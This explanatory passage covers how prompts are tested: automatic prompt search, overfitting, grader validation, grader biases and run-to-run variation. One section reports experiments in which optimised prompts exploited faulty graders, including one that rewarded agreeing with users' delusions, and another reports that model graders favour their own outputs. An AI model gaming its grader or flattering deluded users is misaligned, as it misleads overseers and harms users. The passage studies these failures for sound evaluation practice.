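Disagreements are worth reading individually because they often reveal gaps in the labelling rules. They also tend to involve categories that are easy to confuse, and such mistakes are especially harmful if the labelled cases later become examples in a prompt. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) deliberately mislabelled 30% of a pool of examples. Random wrong labels lowered performance by 3.9 points, while wrong labels from similar categories lowered it by 7.0, so that using the examples was no longer clearly better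 than using none.

### Letting a program search for the prompt

A program can revise a prompt automatically if it has a labelled set and a grader. Schulhoff and colleagues tried this with DSPy, an open-source framework for optimising prompts. Over 16 rounds, it tested different combinations of labelled posts and model-written demonstrations as examples, to find the highest F1 on the development posts. Its best prompt had an F1 of 0.548 on the 100 test posts, with a recall of 0.952 and a precision of 0.385. Those figures correspond to finding 20 of the 21 posts that showed entrapment and wrongly flagging 32 others.

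DSPy's prompt did much better on the test posts than any of the expert's, and it used neither the email nor the "explicitly" rule. But it ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one he had settled on, so the model may account for some of the difference. Schulhoff and colleagues got their best results when a person revised a prompt DSPy had written.

Newer methods rewrite the instructions as well as choosing examples. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that works as follows:

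1. Divide the labelled cases into a feedback set and a selection set. Score the starting prompt on the selection set and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool. GEPA considers prompts that have the top score on at least one selection case, and favours those that lead on many.
3. Run the prompt on a few feedback cases, and record the outputs, the scores and any written explanation of the failures.
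4. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses the problems and writes a revised prompt.
5. Run the revision on the same few cases, and discard it unless the average score improves.
6. Score each surviving revision on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 2 is unusual. A search that always revises the current best prompt tends to get stuck on variations of one idea. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, that simpler strategy gained an average of 6.05 points, compared with 12.44 for GEPA's.

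Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.03 to 65.22. The largest gain, from 38 to 69, was on questions that require information from several documents. One of the starting prompts for these questions was a single line asking for a search query. GEPA expanded it into a page of instructions, including advice to search for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question.

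### Overfitting and the held-out set

A prompt can overfit to the visible cases if it includes an instruction that suits only a few of them. Choosing the prompt with the best of many scores can also cause overfitting, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses this "winner's curse" in experiments that compare versions of a product.

Suppose a developer writes 40 versions of a prompt, each right on 70% of inputs, and scores them all on the same 50 cases. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 83% on average, which looks like a 13-point improvement even though no version is better than the others. Real versions share many of their errors, so the false improvement is usually smaller.

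The remedy is to keep three groups of cases. The developer reads the failures in the first, uses the second to choose between versions, and scores the chosen prompt on the third, the held-out set. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design in its automatic search. If the developer revises the prompt after seeing the held-out score, those cases become development cases, and the developer needs new held-out cases for the next estimate.

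Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested 17 automatically revised prompts and found an average gain of 7.9 points on the cases used for selection and 5.2 on held-out cases. The gap was much wider on a legal task, deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay. With one model, accuracy rose by 20 points on the 25 selection cases but by only 2 points, a single case, on the 49 held-out ones. With another model, it rose by 12 points on the selection cases and fell by 2 on the held-out ones. The fall was a net loss of one case, as eight answers became right and nine became wrong. In a separate check, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser had access to the test cases and 73.4% when it did not.

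Small selection sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their scores on 120 held-out cases differed by more than 8 points.

Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to improve a research agent, a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They scored each report from 0 to 1. The winning prompt raised scores by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select it, but by only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner on a few tasks with a noisy grader. The training questions and answers that made up nearly half of the prompt explain little of the gap, because the prompt gained only 0.090 even on those questions.

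They then deleted the memorised answers and kept the general rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim. On 100 held-out tasks, this shorter prompt kept about 57% of the gain, although the sample was too small to rule out the possibility that it had no effect. They call it a hand-written baseline, but its rules came from the search, so the result doesn't show that a person would have thought of those rules.

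The danger of overfitting varies widely between studies. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% with 30 training examples, while the unrevised prompt scored 62.4%. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used 30 training questions in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, but saw no overfitting after 100 rounds of revision. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tuned prompts on 150 hospital notes and found little change on another 150, though it measured agreement between prompts, not accuracy. A developer can't tell in advance whether prompts will overfit on a new task, so a held-out set is worth using.

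Reading the prompt also helps detect overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) lists growing length and narrow instructions about particular samples as common signs, and both were visible in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt.

### Faults that the search inherits

An automatic search raises whatever score the tests produce. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that if the search exploits a grader's mistakes, the score can rise while performance stays the same or gets worse. Biddulph and Carroll showed this by running GEPA with deliberately faulty scoring. In one task, the model had to build a chain of words and then criticise its own answer. The grader read the criticism along with the answer, so a response could score higher by leaving the criticism out. In another, the scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

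The measured scores generally rose while the true quality fell. The winning prompts usually described the exploit in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the bad behaviour. A few prompts produced the bad behaviour indirectly, which a reader could easily miss. The models writing the revisions seemed to avoid exploiting the scoring, so in these runs Biddulph and Carroll told them to look for exploits. The experiment doesn't show how often the models would write such prompts without that encouragement.

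Melcer and colleagues found a false rule that emerged without any such encouragement. In their puzzles, the model had to work out which characters were telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer was "unknown". One optimised prompt included the claim that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" too often, and that was rarely the right answer. A held-out set does not protect against this if "unknown" is equally rare in it. Someone who knew the puzzles could have spotted the false rule by reading the prompt.

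Melcer and colleagues gave the optimiser incorrect labels during training and found no significant loss in accuracy, probably because the optimiser was mostly learning general habits, such as reasoning before answering. Wrong labels may matter more in the cases used to choose between prompts, where they appeared to reduce accuracy on one of three tasks in an exploratory test with only five trials per condition.

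The score can be wrong for the task even when every label is right. DSPy maximised F1 on the entrapment posts, as Schulhoff had tried to do, and F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Schulhoff and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably wrong for the task, because missing someone at risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm. If the specification had instead been the highest precision with a recall of at least 0.95, only the first of the expert's prompts in the first table would have qualified, and his best prompt by F1 would have failed.

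## Grading outputs that have no single right answer

Each forum post in Schulhoff's data had one label, so a line of code could grade the model's answer. A product description or a reply to an angry customer has no single right answer, so the developer has to decide what makes an output good and then find a grader that applies that decision consistently. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched developers try to do both at once. The models they used are long out of date, but later researchers still build on the study's main finding.

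### Building graders with a model's help

Shankar and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen, which helps a developer create graders for a single prompt. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests pass-or-fail criteria based on the prompt, such as a limit on length. The developer edits, deletes or adds to them.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. Each is a Python function or an instruction for a model grader.
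3. While the candidates run on the prompt's outputs, the developer marks some of those outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the developer's marks, and reports how closely the checks match them.

The team first tried the selection method on two prompts without outside users. One prompt extracted information from 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients, and the other wrote descriptions of 100 products. Two of the researchers graded every output by hand and gave EvalGen 16 grades per prompt. The three checks for the medical prompt caught only 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. The four checks for the product prompt caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. At those rates, the medical checks would pass about 83% of outputs when only 68% were good, and the product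 checks would pass about 44% when 51% were good.

Nine practitioners with experience of building software on language models then used the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers supplied a prompt that extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' ratings of how well the final checks matched their own grades ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

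### Criteria drift

The ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift.

Some participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of fault they hadn't expected. Others changed what an existing criterion meant. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most be proper nouns.

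Another problem came from the prompt's instruction "Do not extract hashtags as entities." One participant took this to mean that a tweet containing "#Nike" should produce no entry for Nike. Another wanted the entry, but without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which looked for the hash character and so matched only the second participant's grades. A careful reader could have noticed this ambiguity before running anything. The change to the proper-noun rule would have been much harder to foresee, because it was made in response to the model's outputs.

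Later studies describe similar changes. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed draft criteria for grading an educational chatbot and made them more descriptive. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from outputs so that users don't have to state them first. The paper also notes that discovering criteria isn't enough for scoring, because the resulting rules must cover every input, including those where several criteria interact.

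This looks like a serious objection to testing against a specification written in advance. If people can't complete the specification until they have seen outputs, they can't test those outputs against a finished specification. The proper-noun example strengthens the objection because the participants lowered the standard to fit the model. A developer who does that often enough can make any prompt pass. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have solved the problem, since people revise their criteria in response to outputs and new outputs keep arriving.

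The best approach is to number each version of the specification, save the outputs, and grade the old outputs again whenever the specification changes. Suppose prompt A passes 60% of the time under version 1, which requires every entity to be a proper noun. The developer relaxes the rule in version 2 and writes prompt B, which passes 88% of the time. When the developer regrades prompt A's saved outputs under version 2, 85% pass. The new prompt therefore accounts for only 3 points of the 28-point gain, and the relaxed rule accounts for the other 25.

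Regrading takes little effort when the grader is code or a model, but much more when it is a person. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) offers a method that takes less work. People rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers used a set of control ideas to separate changes in the raters' standards from changes in the quality of the ideas. A developer could do the same by mixing some old outputs into each new batch.

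Versioning the criteria leaves a record if a developer lowers the standard, though it doesn't prevent the change. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on model graders, includes questions about whether the criteria changed after tuning and why the tuning stopped. The developer should also settle the criteria on development outputs and freeze them before grading the held-out set, or the criteria will be fitted to the held-out outputs too.

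Criteria drift means that a specification can't be finished before the first run, but the developer can still test against a fixed version of it. It's unclear how much drift to expect in practice. Most participants were working on a task the researchers had chosen, so they had little reason to hold firm views about hashtags beforehand. A developer who knows what a product needs may start with more stable criteria.

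### Checks from the history of a prompt

A developer's edits to a prompt record how their criteria change. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) used such edits to generate checks automatically. In its example, a developer working on a prompt for film recommendations first adds an instruction to be concise, then a limit of 100 words. The second edit suggests that long outputs were still a problem, and a word count can check whether outputs meet the new limit.

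SPADE, also now mainly of historical interest, grew out of a study of 19 prompts, each with between 3 and 11 saved versions. Many edits between versions told the model to include or exclude something, which a check can test. GPT-4 turned each edit into candidate checks, often more than 50 per prompt. An optimisation program then looked for a small set of checks that caught at least 60% of the known bad outputs while wrongly failing at most 25% of the good ones.

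The program has to evaluate the checks as a set because their errors accumulate. An output must pass every check, so one mistaken check is enough to fail it. For a prompt that suggested outfits, each of the 67 checks wrongly failed no more than 25% of the good outputs, which was the limit, but together they wrongly failed 88%.

Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine prompts with about 75 labelled outputs each. Their baseline kept every check that met the 25% limit by itself. They report that SPADE used 14% fewer checks and reduced false failures by 21%, but their results for the individual prompts show that both figures are percentage points. The average share of good outputs that wrongly failed fell from about 32% with the baseline to 10% with SPADE, a reduction of two thirds. However, SPADE caught about 93% of the bad outputs, while the baseline caught nearly all of them. The team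 measured these rates on the same outputs that SPADE used to choose the checks, so the checks would probably do worse on new ones.

SPADE can't recover a requirement that never appeared in any version of the prompt. GPT-4 also wrote some useless checks. For an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, it produced code that searched the output for phrases such as "unrelated".

### Code, people and models as graders

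*Building evals* (Albert, 2024), a guide published by Anthropic, recommends grading with code wherever the task allows it, because the developer pays for grading every time the test runs. The three kinds of grader compare roughly as follows.

| Grader | What it can detect | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Format, length, exact answers, required or banned phrases | Almost nothing per output | Failing good outputs in an unexpected form; checking a keyword instead of the meaning |
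| Person | Almost anything, including faults that only an expert would notice | High, and slow | Tiredness, miscounting, judging by appearance, changing standards |
| Model | Tone, relevance, whether a text supports a claim | One paid request or more per output | Passing plausible mistakes; preferring certain lengths, formats or sources |

Code is the natural way to check most output rules. Some EvalGen participants said they trusted code more than themselves to check a word count.

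Human graders are the usual standard for judging other graders, but they make mistakes too. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people relied on surface features such as length and the number of references. They also merged separate criteria into a general impression, and their judgements shifted between rounds.

Model graders can assess criteria that code can't, but their verdicts may differ from those of the people they stand in for. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), the strongest model graders matched developers' preferences between pieces of code only 6% to 18% above random guessing. Those were overall preferences, which depend on unwritten criteria, so a model grader should do better with a narrow question.

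One of Albert's test cases shows how to write such a question. A user asks an assistant to email Jane about meeting outside the office at 9am, but the assistant has no way to send email. A weak grading instruction would be:

> Pass the reply if it deals with the request appropriately.

A precise version, adapted from Albert's, would be:

> The assistant cannot send email. The reply passes if it makes this clear, and it may also offer a draft for the user to send. It fails if it claims to send the message, tries to send it, or asks for details needed to send it, such as Jane's address.

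A model grader following the weak instruction could reasonably pass a reply that asks for Jane's address, since a human assistant might ask for it too. The precise instruction settles both that case and whether a draft is acceptable. Albert has the grader reason about the reply before it outputs "correct" or "incorrect". He concludes that Claude's grading was highly accurate, but his demonstration has only three outputs, far too few to support that conclusion.

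### Measuring a model grader's mistakes

To validate a model grader, the developer has people label a sample of outputs as good or bad without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader then judges the same outputs. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The developer needs both because, as with accuracy in the sentiment example, high overall agreement can hide a specificity of zero.

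The sample should exclude outputs that the developer used to write the grading instruction. *PromptOps* (2026) also recommends comparing how closely the grader agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other, which was the fairer standard for the entrapment prompt.

Once the developer knows the two rates, a formula can correct the observed pass rate. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The grader passes a share $s$ of the good outputs and mistakenly passes a share $1 - c$ of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate $p$ is:

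$$p = \theta s + (1 - \theta)(1 - c)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% passes 80% of outputs. The corrected rate is $(0.80 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.50/0.65$, or about 77%. To check this, imagine 1,000 outputs, of which 769 are good. The grader passes 95% of the good ones (731) and 30% of the 231 bad ones (69), for a total of 800, or 80%.

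The correction is small here only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If half the outputs were good, the same grader would report a pass rate of 62.5%. It would overstate any true pass rate below about 86% and understate any above it. It would also shrink differences between prompts, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 6.5.

The formula assumes that the human labels are right, that the grader does better than chance ($s + c > 1$), and that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new outputs as on the labelled sample. But the share of good outputs can differ between the two sets, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage over several other corrections.

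A small validation sample adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the 80% came from 1,000 outputs, and the developer estimated the grader's error rates from 100 good and 100 bad outputs. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 85% for the true pass rate. With only 20 good and 20 bad outputs, the interval runs from 64% to 100%. Grading more outputs with the model barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

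It may be better to skip the model grader. At a true pass rate of 77%, people would have to label about 430 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 bad ones. Those labels alone would estimate the pass rate to within about 4 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for the same number of human labels, a model grader with equal sensitivity and specificity improves on the estimate from human labels alone only if both exceed roughly 85%, and even then only if the true pass rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven models they tested was accurate enough on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

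The stronger reason to validate a model grader is that the developer can then reuse it. After people have labelled one sample, the developer can grade every later revision of the prompt without them, provided the grader's error rates stay the same.

### Biases towards position, length and a model's own output

Error rates may change between prompts because model graders respond to features unrelated to quality, such as the position of each output in a side-by-side comparison. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same position. But the two responses in each pair were identical, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested graders that handle images as well as text. It reversed the order of different responses and found that some graders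 were much more sensitive to order than others.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik combined this with a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points.

The effect of length varied between models. Soumik paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long but no better. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five models strongly preferred text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content, scoring between 0.40 and 0.76.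 Two people who judged some of the same pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and then each model ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete. The physicians' own review of the answers was unfinished.

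All eight models favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven ranked it. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. This gap is a better measure of bias than how often a model prefers its own answers, because those answers may actually be better. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other models also ranked it first overall.

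Hiding the authors' names doesn't solve the problem, because the models showed this preference without seeing them. Revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Names can still matter in other settings, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates, so it is sensible to leave them out.

Ansari and colleagues could compare the models only with one another. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. Some models were still over 50% more likely to pass a failing output if it was their own. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failing output if it was its own, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On the instruction-following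 tasks, the effect was clear for only two of the 12 models. Taking a majority vote among models from five different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Self-preference may matter less when a developer compares two prompts on one model, because the same model wrote both sets of outputs. It matters more when the developer moves the prompt to a new model. If the old model is still the grader, it may mark the new model's outputs down because they are unfamiliar.

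A grader's bias towards length can mislead a developer even when the model stays the same. Suppose a revised prompt produces longer replies that are no better, so the true pass rate stays at 77%. The extra length makes bad replies more convincing, so the grader's specificity drops from 70% to 50%, and the observed pass rate rises from 80% to about 85%. If the developer corrects the observed rate using the old specificity, the estimate is 84%, a false improvement of 7 points.

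Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error when using one set of error rates to compare two models. The quantity $s + c - 1$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions graded by Mistral Large, it was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models in such cases can reverse the comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests the corrected result favoured the worse model with high confidence.

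Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model being compared. The same precaution makes sense for two versions of a prompt, so people should label some outputs from both. The developer should also repeat the validation when the grader changes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may update or retire a model without notice, so a grader's error rates can change even if nobody has edited its instructions.

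## The same questions asked 100 times

The same prompt and input may produce a different output on another run, so even a perfect grader's verdict applies only to the output it graded. Multiple-choice questions make this variation easy to study because a line of code can grade the answers. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two models each of 198 questions 100 times.

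Meincke and colleagues compared four prompts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. People with PhDs in the relevant subject get about 65% of them right. The researchers tested summer 2024 versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with the temperature set to zero. The baseline prompt asked for the correct answer and specified the format of the reply. The second prompt left out the format instruction. The other two changed the opening words, one to "Please answer the following question" and the other to "I order you to answer the following question".

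Each prompt was run 19,800 times on each model, 100 times per question. They used three standards for counting a question as passed: right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. The results for GPT-4o were roughly as follows.

| Prompt | All 100 right | At least 90 right | At least 51 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| No instruction about form | 22% | 30% | 46% |
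| "Please" | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| "I order you" | 22% | 33% | 49% |

With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o answered about one question in six correctly in most runs but not all. It therefore scores 47% if a question counts as correct when most runs are right, and 30% if every run must be right.

Meincke and colleagues also report that under the strictest standard neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they put at 25%. That figure applies to a guesser who picks one option per question and repeats it 100 times. Someone who guessed afresh on each run would practically never get 51 right out of 100, and would score close to zero under all three standards. The models were inconsistent, but this comparison makes them look worse than they were.

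Their conclusion that formatting matters consistently is also doubtful. Removing the formatting instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points under the strictest standard. But the polite and commanding prompts, which are described as changing only the opening words, lowered it by about 7 points, so something other than the missing instruction may explain the drop.

Politeness had large effects on individual questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with "I order you", and another 63 points less often. Across all 198 questions, these effects nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o's scores with the two prompts were within about 4 points of each other under every standard, a gap that chance could explain. The only significant difference was on GPT-4o-mini, where "Please" led by 6.6 points under the majority standard.

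A developer who had tried both openings on only one of those two questions, even 100 times, would have reached a confident but wrong conclusion about politeness. Repeating a case gives an accurate pass rate for that case only, so a developer needs many cases to find out whether an effect is general.

### Where the variation comes from

Most variation between runs is deliberate, because the model draws each token at random. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is:

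$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the cracked kettle example, "Fault" had a probability of 0.80 and "Billing" 0.17. If the remaining 0.03 belongs to a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "Fault" to 0.96 and cuts "Billing" to 0.04. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Fault" approaches 1. Some services also let the developer fix the seed, a number that determines the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed makes only the draws repeatable. It doesn't affect the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

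Rounding explains why outputs can differ at temperature zero, because it makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, a computer calculates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Thinking Machines attributes the changing order to batching, in which a server processes several requests together. A more common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish their parts of a sum at unpredictable times, but when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical every time. The server's processing isn't random, but a developer can't see or control the other requests in the batch.

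Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 replies had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, the model computes every later probability from different text, so the replies tend to diverge further.

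Both birthplaces are correct, so different answers can get the same grade. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured how often grades change by running small open models twice on 6,596 versions of school mathematics problems, always taking the most probable token. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in about equal numbers, so average accuracy stayed much the same. At a rate of 2%, if the developer ran the same test twice, about two of the online shop's 200 messages would newly fail and two would newly pass. If the developer had edited the prompt between the two runs, the edit would seem to have caused those changes.

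The Wharton runs varied more than this might suggest, but a model has many more chances to get a question wrong in 100 runs than in two. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, two runs will get different grades only about one time in ten, yet at least one of 100 runs will almost certainly be wrong.

Nondeterminism at temperature zero is avoidable. Thinking Machines replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman became identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted these routines. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026)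 examines whether further training can reduce the number of tokens that flip, and warns that many regression suites are still written as if a prompt had only one output at temperature zero.

Developers who run their own models can use such routines to reproduce a failure exactly, which makes it easier to diagnose. Most people who rent a model from a commercial service don't have that choice. A repeatable output also isn't necessarily a good one. If the model is almost evenly split between "Fault" and "Billing", the routines ensure that the same message always gets the same answer, but a slightly reworded message may still get the other.

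### How much newer models vary

GPT-4o is out of date, and some newer models are very consistent when the answer is short. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict people's answers to two survey questions from descriptions of those people, making each prediction ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.97 between runs of the same model for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other for GPT-5.4-mini.

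Open-ended tasks leave much more room for variation. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), Claude Fable 5 identified the themes in a collection of customer feedback. On average, more than half of its themes changed from one run to the next with 100 records, and nearly three quarters changed with 5,000. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the variation in its data. If someone compares two creative prompts by reading one output from each, the difference they see may be due to chance.

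Average scores can hide this instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times on multiple-choice questions about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, and found standard deviations of at most 0.6 points in the average score. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran two GPT-6 models three times on about 2,500 tasks. Within each type of task, the average pass rate differed by at most 4.7 points between any two repeats, but individual tasks got the same verdict on two repeats only 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and task type. Some of the changed verdicts came from variation in the model grader and the simulated conversation partner.

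Leading models can still fail at tasks that people find simple, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). This benchmark of elementary tasks therefore measures whether a model answers each question correctly on every repeat and on close variants.

### More cases or more runs

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between testing more cases and running each case more often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test cases as a random sample of all the inputs that could have been in the test. The average pass rate then has two sources of error: the sample may contain unusually easy or hard cases, and the runs may be lucky or unlucky. With $N$ cases and $K$ runs of each, its variance is:

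$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 / K}{N}$$

The variance between cases, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much their true pass rates differ. The variance within cases, $\sigma_w^2$, is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a case's true pass rate. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, a measure of how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one.

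Suppose a prompt has 100 test cases and passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average is 70%, and every case's pass rate is 20 points from it, so $\sigma_b^2$ is $0.2^2$, or 0.04. The variance within a case is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for the easier half and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the harder half, which averages 0.17. With one run per case, the variance of the average is $(0.04 + 0.17)/100 = 0.0021$, and the standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

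| Runs per case | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 |

Only adding more cases can bring the standard error below 2.0, because rerunning the same cases, however many times, doesn't make the sample any more representative.

For a fixed total of $B = NK$ runs, the variance is $(K\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/B$, which grows with $K$. So if adding cases took no effort, it would be best to run each case only once. In the example, 1,000 runs on 1,000 cases give a standard error of 1.4 points, while 100 cases with ten runs each give 2.4. Adding cases takes almost no effort when the grader needs no labels, as when it checks that a part-of-speech tag is one of 38 strings. The developer can then use a new sentence for each run.

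Labelled cases usually cost much more than runs. If a case costs $a$ and a run costs $b$, the best number of runs per case is:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{a}{b}}$$

If labelling a case costs $1 and a run costs 5 cents, this gives $\sqrt{4.25 \times 20}$, or about nine runs in the example. A budget of $150 would pay for 103 cases with nine runs each, for a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.8 points for 142 cases with one run each. The developer can estimate the two variances roughly beforehand from a small trial with a few runs per case.

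To calculate the standard error from real results, the developer should average the runs for each case, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of cases. Miller warns against pooling all the outputs as if they were independent. In the example, pooling would treat 100 cases with ten runs each as 1,000 separate observations and give a standard error of 1.4 points instead of the true 2.4.

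Cases can also depend on one another. If the shop's 100 messages came from only ten customers, they would contain less information than messages from 100 different people. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) adds that the usual correction still understates the uncertainty when there are only a few groups, which is a reason to collect cases from many sources from the start.

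Sometimes the developer cares only about the cases in the test, as with a regression suite made up of past failures that must not return. The variance between cases then no longer adds to the standard error, which is 1.3 points for ten runs of each of the 100 cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes this distinction and also shows that repeated runs help more when two systems answer the same questions, because much of the difference in difficulty between questions cancels out.

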